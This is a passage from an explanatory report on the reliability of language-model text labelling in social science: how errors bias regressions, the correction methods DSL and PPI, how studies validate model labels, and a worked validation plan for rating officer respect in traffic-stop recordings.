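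Labels also differ between language models. Yang and colleagues (2025), cited by Hong and colleagues, compared models on material from 14 published studies. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Switching language models often changed the regression results too.

### The same hypothesis with many models and prompts

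Baumann and colleagues measured how often such changes lead to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 annotation tasks with existing reference labels from 21 published studies, including tasks from Gilardi and colleagues. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels.

Baumann and colleagues used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. In one task, the models labelled sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher might then test whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis by running a regression with the reference labels, which mostly came from people, and again with each set of machine labels. They treated the result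 from the reference labels as correct.

The table shows the results for the best model, the worst model and labels chosen at random.

| Result with machine labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where the reference labels showed none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed a difference that the reference labels showed | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Found the opposite difference | 4% | 16% | 4% |
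| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates above it, so it gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The actual share of wrong conclusions depends on how many of the tested differences are real. For GPT-4o, that share would be 26% if none were real and 36% if all were. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, did hardly better overall than random labels.

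Even when a model's estimate of a difference had the right direction, its size was often wrong. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 41% on average, and only 2.7% were within 10% of the correct size.

Some of these errors are minor. If the reference labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the machine labels give 0.04, Baumann and colleagues count a false positive even though the results are almost the same. The risk of a false positive rose to nearly 70% close to the 0.05 threshold, but it stayed high far from it. The test was also easier than real research in one way, because they removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed.

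The risk of a wrong conclusion varied from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology. High agreement with the reference labels offered limited protection. On one task about essays, some machine labels had an F1 score of 93% and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed closely.

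Larger models did better, though the gains shrank with size. The risk was 50% for the Llama model with one billion parameters, 37% for the one with eight billion and 32% for the one with 70 billion. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

A researcher can also easily get a wanted result by trying many models and prompts and reporting only the combination that produced it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the reference labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant one. Where the reference labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%.

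The number of attempts explains part of this. Eighteen models and at least five prompts give 90 or more tries at each hypothesis, and some of the models were so weak that a reviewer would question their use. But even with only the seven best models, a researcher could still find a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Because readers of the finished article couldn't detect this, Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

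### Labels that lean toward the acceptable answer

People sometimes give survey answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for a similar bias in language models' labels. Three small models (seven billion parameters each) labelled tweets for hate speech and for the writer's position on abortion, among other tasks. According to the human labels, 43% of the tweets in the hate-speech set were hateful and 67.5% of those in the abortion set opposed abortion.

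| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly flagged | Estimated share hateful | Estimated share opposing abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 43.9% |

The models made different kinds of errors on hate speech. Mistral and Qwen2.5 flagged more than half of the harmless tweets. Zephyr made errors of both kinds here, but on a separate task it missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. Kotte interprets both over-flagging and under-flagging as social desirability, since a model may avoid an unpleasant label or apply it too readily to avoid seeming permissive. This interpretation is hard to disprove because it fits errors in both directions, and the models may simply have been bad at classifying the tweets.

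The abortion results are more consistent. All three models underestimated opposition by 24 to 40 percentage points and labelled too many tweets neutral. The models may tend toward moderate answers, or they may have used the neutral label whenever a tweet implied a position without stating it. The result comes from only 280 tweets on one topic, and Kotte warns that larger models may behave differently.

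Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion was 37.1% when the prompt stressed safety and fairness, and 53.9% when the prompt let the model write out some reasoning first. Both estimates are well below 67.5%.

Zephyr's estimate of the share of hate speech was exactly right, but only because its false positives and false negatives cancelled out. They would not cancel out in a set of tweets with a different share of hate speech. Suppose 10% of one group's tweets and 70% of another's were hateful. With the same error rates, Zephyr would estimate the shares at about 28% and 55%, shrinking the gap between the groups from 60 percentage points to 27. A researcher who checked only the overall share in the original data would miss this problem.

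### Labels from memory

A model can also give a true label that the text does not support. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this with short passages about 995 famous people. They told three commercial models to label each person's occupation, age and country using only what the passage stated or clearly implied, and to answer "cannot determine" otherwise. They also tested the same passages with unfamiliar names for comparison.

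When a passage contradicted a model's prior knowledge, for instance by describing a celebrity as a plumber, all three models followed the passage. When the passage gave no relevant information, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes filled in the answer from prior knowledge. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment when the passage said only that she likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. Across all the famous names, it filled in the occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%. It never did so for the invented names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "cannot determine" every time.

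Of GPT-5.6 Luna's 359 unsupported labels, 354 were factually correct, so checking them against an encyclopedia would reveal almost no errors. Human annotators who recognized the names might supply the same answers. Pressure in the prompt raised the rate of unsupported occupations to 25.7% when it warned that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project, and to 29.3% when it offered a bonus for specific answers.

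Two simple precautions eliminated these errors. One was to add a sentence telling the model that the person was not the famous namesake, but this lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%. The other was to replace every name with a placeholder, which worked better in these passages because pronouns still indicated gender.

A model might rate a well-known speaker partly on reputation. This risk is probably small for ordinary police transcripts, because few drivers or patrol officers are famous, but it is greater for economics seminars. In a separate test, Wang and Song found that putting a famous name on a job application with almost no other information raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's rating of the applicant's leadership by 0.28 points out of ten. Researchers can remove names before scoring, as the Oakland team did for its human raters.

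Removing names is not enough if the model's training data covered the event itself. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue in *Large Language Models* that a test of prediction is valid only if the model was not trained on the researcher's texts. A current model's training data almost certainly included accounts of how the police encounter with George Floyd ended, so a correct forecast from the first 27 seconds would not show that the model can predict escalation from the recording. Researchers can avoid this problem by using recordings made after the model's training data ends, or footage that has never been public.

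### Why high accuracy does not protect a regression

If the model's mistakes were unrelated to the groups being compared, they would mostly hide differences. For example, if a model catches 80% of disrespectful stops and wrongly flags 10% of the others in every group, the measured gap between groups will be only 70% of the true gap. This is probably one reason missed differences were the most common error in Baumann and colleagues' study.

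Mistakes that are related to the groups can create a difference, as they did when a classifier handled one dialect worse than another. The earlier formula for a measured gap extends to any linear regression:

coefficient with machine labels = coefficient with human labels + coefficient from a regression of the errors

Here an error is the machine label minus the human label, and all three regressions use the same explanatory variables. The result of the formula depends on whether the errors rise or fall with the variable of interest, not on their average size.

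Suppose a police department wants to know whether officers are less respectful at night. It has 1,000 daytime and 1,000 nighttime stops, and officers were disrespectful in 10% of each. A language model labels every daytime stop correctly but wrongly labels 100 respectful nighttime stops as disrespectful, perhaps because officers on noisy streets use short, blunt sentences. The model is 95% accurate, with 100 errors in 2,000 stops, but the department would find disrespect in 20% of nighttime stops and 10% of daytime stops. If the same 100 errors were spread evenly over day and night, both rates would be 15%.

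Errors in 5% of the labels can shift the gap between two equally large groups by at most ten percentage points. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) says that a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias", which is too strong for such a comparison. But the maximum shift grows as one group gets smaller. If only 200 of the 2,000 stops had been at night, the same 100 errors would have raised the nighttime rate from 10% to 60%. Studies of policing often compare a large group with a small one, so high overall accuracy is least reassuring in those studies.

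Errors often vary with something researchers care about. In the baseball surveys, the predictions were too low for fans who mentioned problems. If one team's fans wrote more about the lines for food, the model would make them look less satisfied than other teams' fans, even if their ratings were the same. Ludwig and colleagues tried different models and prompts on questions in finance and political economy, and found that the choice of model and prompt could change a coefficient's size, direction and statistical significance. Without human labels for comparison, a researcher can't tell which result is closest to the truth.

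### Correcting the labels

Researchers can estimate the language model's labelling errors from a sample of texts that people have labelled, and then remove the effect of those errors from the result. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) describe two methods for this, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference.

Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning. It replaces each machine label with a corrected outcome:

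corrected outcome = machine label + (human label − machine label) / sampling probability

A text's sampling probability is the chance that the researchers select it for human labelling. The second term applies only to the selected texts, so the corrected outcome for every other text is the machine label. The researchers then run their regression on the corrected outcomes.

The earlier example about dialect shows how this works. A classifier labelled 28% of 1,000 Black drivers and 20% of 1,000 white drivers as hostile, although the true rate was 20% in both groups. Suppose people now label 200 randomly chosen stops from each group, which makes the sampling probability 0.2. A hostile driver is coded as 1 and any other driver as 0. If the samples reflect the classifier's error rates exactly, they will contain these cases:

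| Sampled stop | Corrected outcome | Black drivers | White drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and human labels agree | Same as the machine label | 168 | 184 |
| Machine wrongly labelled the driver hostile | 1 + (0 − 1)/0.2 = −4 | 24 | 8 |
| Machine missed a hostile driver | 0 + (1 − 0)/0.2 = 5 | 8 | 8 |

An outcome of −4 looks strange for a yes-or-no question. It arises because each sampled mistake stands for itself and for about four similar mistakes among the stops that nobody checked. For Black drivers, the machine labels add up to 280. The 24 false labels lower the total by five each and the eight missed cases raise it by five each:

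280 − (24 × 5) + (8 × 5) = 200

The corrected rate is therefore 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. For white drivers, the two corrections cancel out, so the rate stays at 20% and the false eight-point gap disappears.

Researchers do not have to give every text the same chance of being selected for human labelling. They might select half of the stops that the machine flagged and a tenth of the rest, to find more hostile drivers for the same money. Each hostile driver that the machine missed and people found would then count as ten. According to Baumann and colleagues, the method remains valid however biased the machine labels are, provided that the researchers know each text's probability of selection and no probability is zero. If people check only the texts that the model marks as uncertain, the method can't correct the model's confident mistakes, because those texts have no chance of selection.

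Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the same idea. To correct an average, they subtract the machine's average error in the human-labelled sample:

corrected average = average machine label − average of (machine label − human label)

For the Black drivers, this is 28% − 8% = 20%, the same answer as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to medians and regression coefficients, and prove that its confidence intervals are valid without assumptions about how the machine makes its predictions. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed that the method keeps false positives at the intended rate. An older correction by Wang and colleagues (2020) did so only under very strong assumptions.

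### The cost in human labels and precision

A corrected estimate is less precise than an estimate from machine labels alone appears to be. The table shows the gap in hostility between Black and white drivers under three analyses of the same example. In a real study, the estimates would also vary by chance.

| Labels used | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels for all 2,000 stops | 8 points | 4.3 to 11.7 |
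| Human labels for 400 stops | 0 points | −7.8 to 7.8 |
| Both, with the correction | 0 points | −6.9 to 6.9 |

The first interval is the narrowest and the only one that excludes the true value. The corrected interval is only slightly narrower than the one from human labels alone. In this example, adding the machine labels narrows the interval about as much as 55 more human labels per group would.

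Having the machine label more stops would barely narrow the corrected interval. Even with an unlimited number, the interval would still be about 6.7 points either way, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the 400 stops that people checked. To halve the interval, people would have to label about 1,600 stops. At the Los Angeles project's average of about $600 a stop, that would cost about $960,000, compared with $240,000 for 400 stops. Labeling for a single question should cost less, because that project's annotators answered many questions about each stop.

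A more accurate model saves more human labeling. If the model were wrong about 5% of stops in each group, with false and missed labels equally common, the corrected interval would extend 5.3 points either way. Without the model, researchers would need about 440 human labels per group to get the same precision, more than twice as many as with it.

Whether the correction helps at all depends on how common the behavior is. Angelopoulos and colleagues give this interval for an average:

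corrected average ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / number of human labels + variance of the machine labels / number of machine labels)

With human labels alone, the first variance would be that of the human labels, and there would be no second term. The correction therefore improves precision only if the machine's errors vary less than the human labels do. The next table applies this to the hypothetical classifier that catches 80% of disrespectful stops and wrongly flags 10% of the others, assuming a very large number of machine labels.

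| Share of stops that are disrespectful | Variance of human labels | Variance of errors | Corrected interval compared with human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.148 | 23% narrower |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.098 | 43% wider |

When disrespect is rare, nearly all the human labels are 0, so they vary little, while the classifier still produces false alarms. Researchers using this basic correction would then do better to discard the machine labels. A refined version can give the machine labels less weight. With a weight of about 0.28 instead of 1, the interval in the second row would be about a tenth narrower than with human labels alone. Baumann and colleagues tested one such method, confidence-driven inference, which estimates the weight from the data.

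This helps to explain why studies disagree about the value of correction. Ludwig and colleagues found that corrected estimates were often more precise than estimates from human labels alone, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that human labels alone did best on average. With 100 human labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected machine labels. With 1,000, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%, lower than for any method that used a language model. The models were inaccurate on many of the tasks Baumann and colleagues studied, so on those tasks the machine labels added little information to the human labels.

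Both correction methods reduced false positives in that study, and confidence-driven inference brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also increased the share of real differences missed, by up to 60 percentage points compared with combining the human and machine labels without correction. The uncorrected analysis missed fewer because its intervals were too narrow, so it reported more differences, both real and false. The reference results also came from all the labels in each dataset, often thousands, so any analysis with only 100 human labels would have missed some.

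The correction also requires human labels that were not used to develop the prompt. If researchers adjust a prompt until it works well on 200 labelled stops and then use the same stops for the correction, the errors on those stops will be smaller than on the others, and the correction will be too weak. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to keep the labelled texts they use for evaluation out of the prompt's examples and any training data.

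### When the human labels are wrong

Both methods treat the human label as the truth, so they pull the result towards whatever the annotators believe. Suppose the annotators don't know African American English and wrongly label 10% of the non-hostile Black drivers as hostile, but make no mistakes about white drivers. Their labels would then put hostility at 28% for Black drivers and 20% for white drivers. A correction based on these labels would reproduce this false gap of eight points, even if the machine had labelled every driver correctly.

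Annotators can also copy the machine's mistakes. Fang and colleagues list several ways to obtain reference labels, including having a strong language model draft them and people verify them. This saves time, but a tired reviewer may accept a wrong label that looks plausible. The human and machine labels are then identical, so the correction is zero and the error stays in the result. Having reviewers label some of the texts without seeing the draft would show how often this happens.

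Annotators who read an automatic transcript have a similar problem. If the speech recognizer turned "I don't consent" into "I do consent", the annotator and the language model will both record agreement, and the correction will not remove the error because their labels match. To correct for transcription errors, the annotators have to listen to the recording.

The correction also depends on the annotators measuring the right construct. If they reward formality when the researchers want to measure respect, the corrected result will be an accurate estimate of formality. A vague definition in the prompt is less harmful than one in the annotators' instructions, because the correction removes the difference it causes between the machine and human labels. The correction can't remove errors in the human labels, because it uses them as the standard.

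Ludwig and colleagues assume that researchers have a labelling method they would apply to every text if they had the resources. It is unclear whose method that would be for respect in traffic stops, since the groups of annotators in Los Angeles gave different ratings. A corrected result would reproduce the views of whichever group supplied the human labels.

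## How researchers validate language-model measures

Statistical correction aligns machine labels with human ones, but researchers still have to show that the human labels measure the right concept. To find out how often researchers do this, Desai and colleagues screened 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 27 used a language model to measure a social concept such as emotion or political ideology. Those 27 papers contained 50 measurement tasks. The model labelled or scored data in 47 of the tasks and simulated survey respondents in the other three.

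### What the published papers did

Most of the researchers did not define the concept for the model. One prompt read, "Is the following post offensive? Answer only with a number", with no explanation of what counts as offensive. The survey's levels of definition come from *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025), a paper about how researchers define the categories they ask models to apply.

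| Level of definition | Example for "protest" | Tasks in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| A word or short phrase | "Is this a protest?" | 29 |
| A dictionary definition | A public, often organized, show of dissent | 7 |
| A stipulative definition, written for one purpose | Three or more people demonstrating in person and in public, without violence on their part | 4 |

For five tasks, the researchers did not publish the prompt, which may explain some of the ten tasks missing from these counts.

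Researchers reported no validation for eight tasks, five of which supplied data for a paper's main analysis. For 39 of the other 42, they compared the model's output with an accepted measure of the same concept, usually human labels. They used only one kind of evidence for 28 of the 42, so at least 25 must have relied on this comparison alone. Few researchers checked whether the model's output tracked a related concept or predicted anything outside the text.

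The comparisons were often weak. In eight tasks, researchers compared the model with ready-made software such as LIWC, which counts words from preset lists, and in six they had not tested the software on their own material. One of the smallest samples that people coded covered 50 of 68,000 posts. If 5% of the posts expressed the concept, a sample of 50 would contain two or three examples, too few to show how often the model misses it.

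The 27 papers are all that Desai and colleagues found in these journals, so the counts describe those journals without sampling error. They are a poor guide to research elsewhere because *PNAS* supplied 13 of the papers, the three sociology journals supplied none, and a single paper contributed ten of the 50 tasks. Six of the 27 papers (22%) had at least one task with no reported validation. If the 27 were a random sample of a wider literature, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 11% to 41%. The survey counted validation practices rather than errors, so it can't show how many of the findings are wrong. Its own coding also has a weakness similar to those it criticizes, since it provides no measure of how often two independent coders would agree. Two people each coded about half the papers, and one reviewed the other's work.

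### Defining, building, testing and revising

The critique is based on a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It starts with a background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word such as "respect". Researchers choose one meaning and write it down as a systematized concept. They then build an instrument that produces scores, test the scores, and use the results to revise the instrument or the definition. Jacobs and Wallach applied this thinking to computational systems, and Wallach and colleagues (2025) extended it to the evaluation of generative AI.

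Researchers need a written definition to work out what has gone wrong. If trained people apply it to the same stops and disagree, the definition is probably unclear or the stops are ambiguous. If the people agree with each other but the model gives different answers, the problem is more likely to be the model or the prompt.

Halterman and Keith compared four established codebooks, the documents that tell coders how to apply each category, and found four different definitions of protest. One excludes violence by protesters, while others include riots. One requires at least three people, and another has no minimum. A report that angry youths smashed shop windows therefore counts as a protest under some codebooks but not others, even if no coder makes a mistake.

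Human annotators used to expose vague definitions by asking questions, such as whether a labor strike counts as a protest, but a language model will usually produce a plausible label without asking. Simulations by Halterman and Keith also show that neither a more accurate model nor statistical correction removes the bias from an incomplete definition, because the human labels contain the same bias. Halterman and Keith assume that a complete codebook gives every text one correct label. This assumption fits protests better than respect, because people can understand the same codebook and still disagree about how respectful an officer was.

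### Whether models follow a codebook

A good definition helps only if the model uses it. In *Codebook LLMs* (2024), Halterman and Keith tested small open models on three political science codebooks. In one test, they added a rule that a category did not apply if the text mentioned an elephant, then added such a mention to some of the texts. A model that follows the codebook should change its answer only when both the rule and the mention are present. In another test, they swapped the category names but kept the definitions in place. The models did poorly on both, which suggests that they relied heavily on what the names usually mean. One model labelled a sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excluded education from that category.

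Halterman and Keith tested one model with one codebook on political violence in Pakistan, removing parts of the codebook step by step. Performance improved near the end, when they dropped the definitions and kept only the category names, but the complete codebook still gave the best result. Desai and colleagues cite this study as evidence that detailed definitions can lower performance, which is a broader claim than the results support.

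In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small models classify what one political actor did to another in news reports. The categories can be hard to tell apart. For example, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, holding it is a protest, and ending it after negotiations is a concession. The average F1 score rose from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases. But reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21.2% of the answers, even though the definitions stayed the same.

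Newer models do better but are still unreliable on fine distinctions. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) had eight models sort sentences from election manifestos into 56 categories. The four stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the right category for 30.9% to 48.4% of sentences and the right broad policy area for 53.1% to 65.4%. Trained coders also found the task difficult in an older test on British and New Zealand manifestos, matching the official category 47% and 60% of the time, though on different sentences.

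A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many of its answers change. When Li and Fang reversed the order of categories within each policy area, the accuracy of the small GPT-5.4-nano moved by only 0.3 percentage points, but 24.1% of its answers changed. This matters if the changes are more common in one group's texts. Stronger models can also make a particular error more often than weaker ones. In three of the four model families, the stronger version mislabeled 60% to 64% of statements opposing economic growth as environmental protection, compared with 38% to 51% for the weaker version.

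Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that a fuller definition can lower some models' performance. After they rewrote an unclear codebook for judging whether foreign policy texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics, agreement among three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha). Most of the recent models also agreed better with the humans, but two older models with seven billion parameters did worse. A longer codebook may be too complicated for a weak model, so researchers need to test the codebook and the model together.

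Nakamura and colleagues also question whether human labels deserve priority. Across tasks from 14 published studies, all but the oldest of their 13 models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Models tended to disagree with people about the same texts that people disagreed about among themselves. This standard was fairly easy to meet, because the three coders were the researchers themselves and had no training or practice on the tasks. On one task, the coders' agreement was no better than chance, so matching it isn't evidence that a model labels well. Similar average agreement also doesn't rule out errors that differ between groups of speakers. The study does show that when a person and a model disagree, there is reason to reread the text before declaring either one wrong.

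### Checklists and replacement tests

In July 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published a checklist called GUIDE-LLM in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They started with 29 possible items and kept the 14 that more than two-thirds of a panel of 80 experts voted to include. Researchers who use the checklist report the exact model version, settings and prompts, how they processed the output, and whether people validated that output. This would help with problems found in the survey, where researchers had explained how they extracted an answer from the model's output in only six of the 50 tasks.

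The checklist promotes disclosure but sets no minimum standard. It has no item on defining the concept, although 29 of the 50 surveyed tasks lacked a definition. Checks for bias and comparisons with other models are optional. A study could therefore complete all 14 items with an undefined concept and a sample of 50 posts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) goes further, recommending that researchers limit their conclusions to what they tested.

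*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a model may replace human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts. Researchers leave out each annotator in turn and check, for each text, whether that annotator or the model comes closer to the remaining annotators.

Suppose Ana and the model do equally well on 80 of 100 stops, the model does better on nine and Ana on 11. The model is at least as good as Ana on 89% of stops, and Ana is at least as good as the model on 91%. The model passes against Ana if:

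Ana's percentage − model's percentage < allowance

The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is than the annotators. To pass against an annotator, the difference between the two must be below the allowance by more than chance would explain. With an allowance of 15 percentage points, the model passes easily even though it did slightly worse. It may replace the annotators if it passes against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

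Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets, but with so many attempts, this doesn't mean that a typical model would pass. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to projects in which different people label different texts, as in Los Angeles. The test repeatedly replaces one human label in a group with the model's and checks whether agreement within the group falls. Models passed in about half of the comparisons on real data, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

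A model that passes either test can replace these annotators on average, but the annotators may not share the views of the people police stop, and the model may make more errors for some groups than for others. For example, if 20 of 100 stops involve drivers who speak African American English, a model could misjudge many of those 20 and still pass.

These standards have little force unless somebody requires them. Desai and colleagues want journals to demand a precise definition, a full description of the instrument and several kinds of validity evidence. Cities and courts could set the same conditions before they buy a score or accept it as evidence. A company that treats its scoring method as a trade secret, as the maker of TrustStat does, would then have to disclose the method or lose the contract.

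### Whether validation costs too much

Language models save time and money, but thorough validation uses up some of both, so a model is often not worth using for a small project. Fang and colleagues point out that labelling by hand can be cheaper once researchers count the time they spend on training and on adjusting prompts. For example, if a study has 1,500 stops and needs 1,000 human ratings to validate a model, the researchers might as well have people rate the other 500.

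The balance changes with scale because validation costs grow much more slowly than the number of texts. At the Los Angeles project's cost per stop, having people rate all 30,000 stops the team plans to score would cost about $18 million, 30 times as much as rating its sample of 1,000.

Halterman and Keith argue that validation can take much less time and money. In their example, one researcher spends two years getting a grant, writing a codebook and labelling by hand. Another spends two weeks on the codebook, a day labelling a random sample and $10 on a language model, then uses the human labels to correct the model's. The second plan is realistic for short news articles. A person who takes two minutes per article can label 240 in an eight-hour day, enough to estimate a share of around 20% to within about five percentage points from the human labels alone. The average Oakland stop lasted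 about 11 minutes, so the same day would cover only about 43 stops, with a margin of about 12 points, and a plan for police footage therefore needs weeks of labelling.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest saving human effort by running several models and having people review only the texts on which the models disagree. This is a good way to find gaps in a codebook, but it misses errors that the models share. Each of the eight models that Li and Fang tested most often erred by labelling opposition to growth as environmental protection. Models that all treat a dialect as rude would also agree with each other. Researchers therefore still need people to label a random sample, a step that Nakamura and colleagues include.

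### A validation plan for officer respect in a new city

Suppose a city records 20,000 traffic stops a year and wants to know whether officers speak as respectfully to Black and Hispanic drivers as to white drivers. Figures in this plan are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

The researchers first limit their claim to how respectful an officer's words seem to the city's residents. The codebook lists what raises a rating on a four-point scale, such as explaining the stop or answering a question, and what lowers it, such as mockery or talking over the driver. It excludes the citation itself, so a polite officer doesn't lose points for writing one. It also covers difficult cases, including urgent orders and informal titles such as "bro". Raters try the codebook on 50 stops, and the researchers revise it until the raters have no new questions. Before seeing any results, the researchers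 decide how accurate the scores must be, as Fang and colleagues advise.

Sixty people rate the stops: 20 residents whom police have recently stopped, 20 other residents and 20 current or former officers. The researchers keep the three groups' ratings separate because the groups may judge the same officer differently. Each group should include people who know local drivers' dialects. Two people from each group rate every stop from the video, which gives six ratings per stop. For a third of the stops, other raters judge a corrected transcript with no information about the driver's race. If the racial gap appears only in the video ratings, the cause could be the officer's tone or the raters' reaction to the driver, and the researchers would need to find out which.

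The sample has to be large enough to compare the model's errors between groups of drivers. Suppose the difference between the model's score and the average human rating has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With n stops per group, the 95% margin for the difference in average error between two groups is:

1.96 × 0.6 × √(2/n)

With 300 stops per group, the margin is about 0.10 points, less than half the 0.23-point gap in respect that human raters found in Oakland on the same kind of scale. Halving the margin would take 1,200 stops per group. The researchers therefore draw 300 random stops for each of the three groups of drivers, with no more than two from any officer. Rating these 900 stops on video takes 5,400 ratings, or 90 per rater. At 20 minutes per rating and $30 an hour, the video ratings would cost $54,000, not including training and the transcript ratings.

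The researchers write the prompt using a separate set of 100 stops, then keep the prompt and the exact model version unchanged. They also score the 900 stops with two other models and with the codebook entries in reverse order. They report the racial gap under every version because Camuffo and colleagues found that small choices of prompt or model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points in tasks from business research. They repeat the scoring with corrected transcripts for 100 stops in each group to see how much of any difference in error comes from speech recognition. They also compare errors for day and night stops, and for drivers who do and don't use dialect features.

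Researchers can compare the scores with outcomes that don't depend on the raters. The city can text drivers a one-question survey within a week of the stop, asking whether the officer treated them with respect. Low scores should go with negative answers, although drivers who distrust the police may be less likely to reply. Researchers can also check the scores against complaints about rudeness. If one stop in 500 leads to a complaint, a year's recordings will include about 40. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average score for those stops would have a margin of error of about 0.25 points, so this check can detect only a fairly large difference. To make sure the score doesn't just measure formality, the researchers check that it predicts these complaints better than it predicts the use of "sir" or "ma'am".

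Before scoring begins, the researchers publish the results that would make them stop:

| Result | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Raters within the same group barely agree, even after two revisions of the codebook | Do not build a score |
| The rater groups find racial gaps in opposite directions | Report each group's ratings and publish no combined score |
| The 95% interval for a difference in error between groups of drivers includes 0.2 points in either direction | Do not compare those groups using uncorrected machine scores |
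| The racial gap changes direction with the model or the order of the codebook | Report only the human ratings |
| Drivers' survey answers have no relation to the scores | Stop describing the score as a measure of respect |

The 0.2-point limit is strict because an error of that size could create or hide a gap like Oakland's. It would still rarely reject a sound tool, because if the true difference in error between two groups were zero, chance would push the interval past the limit only about 3% of the time.

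Passing every check would justify using the scores to compare large groups of stops, but not to discipline or promote an officer, because the plan includes no test of whether an individual officer's average is accurate. Camuffo and colleagues likewise advise against using language-model labels for high-stakes decisions about individuals. The researchers should have people rate a new random sample each year, and again whenever the model version changes or officers learn which phrases raise their scores.
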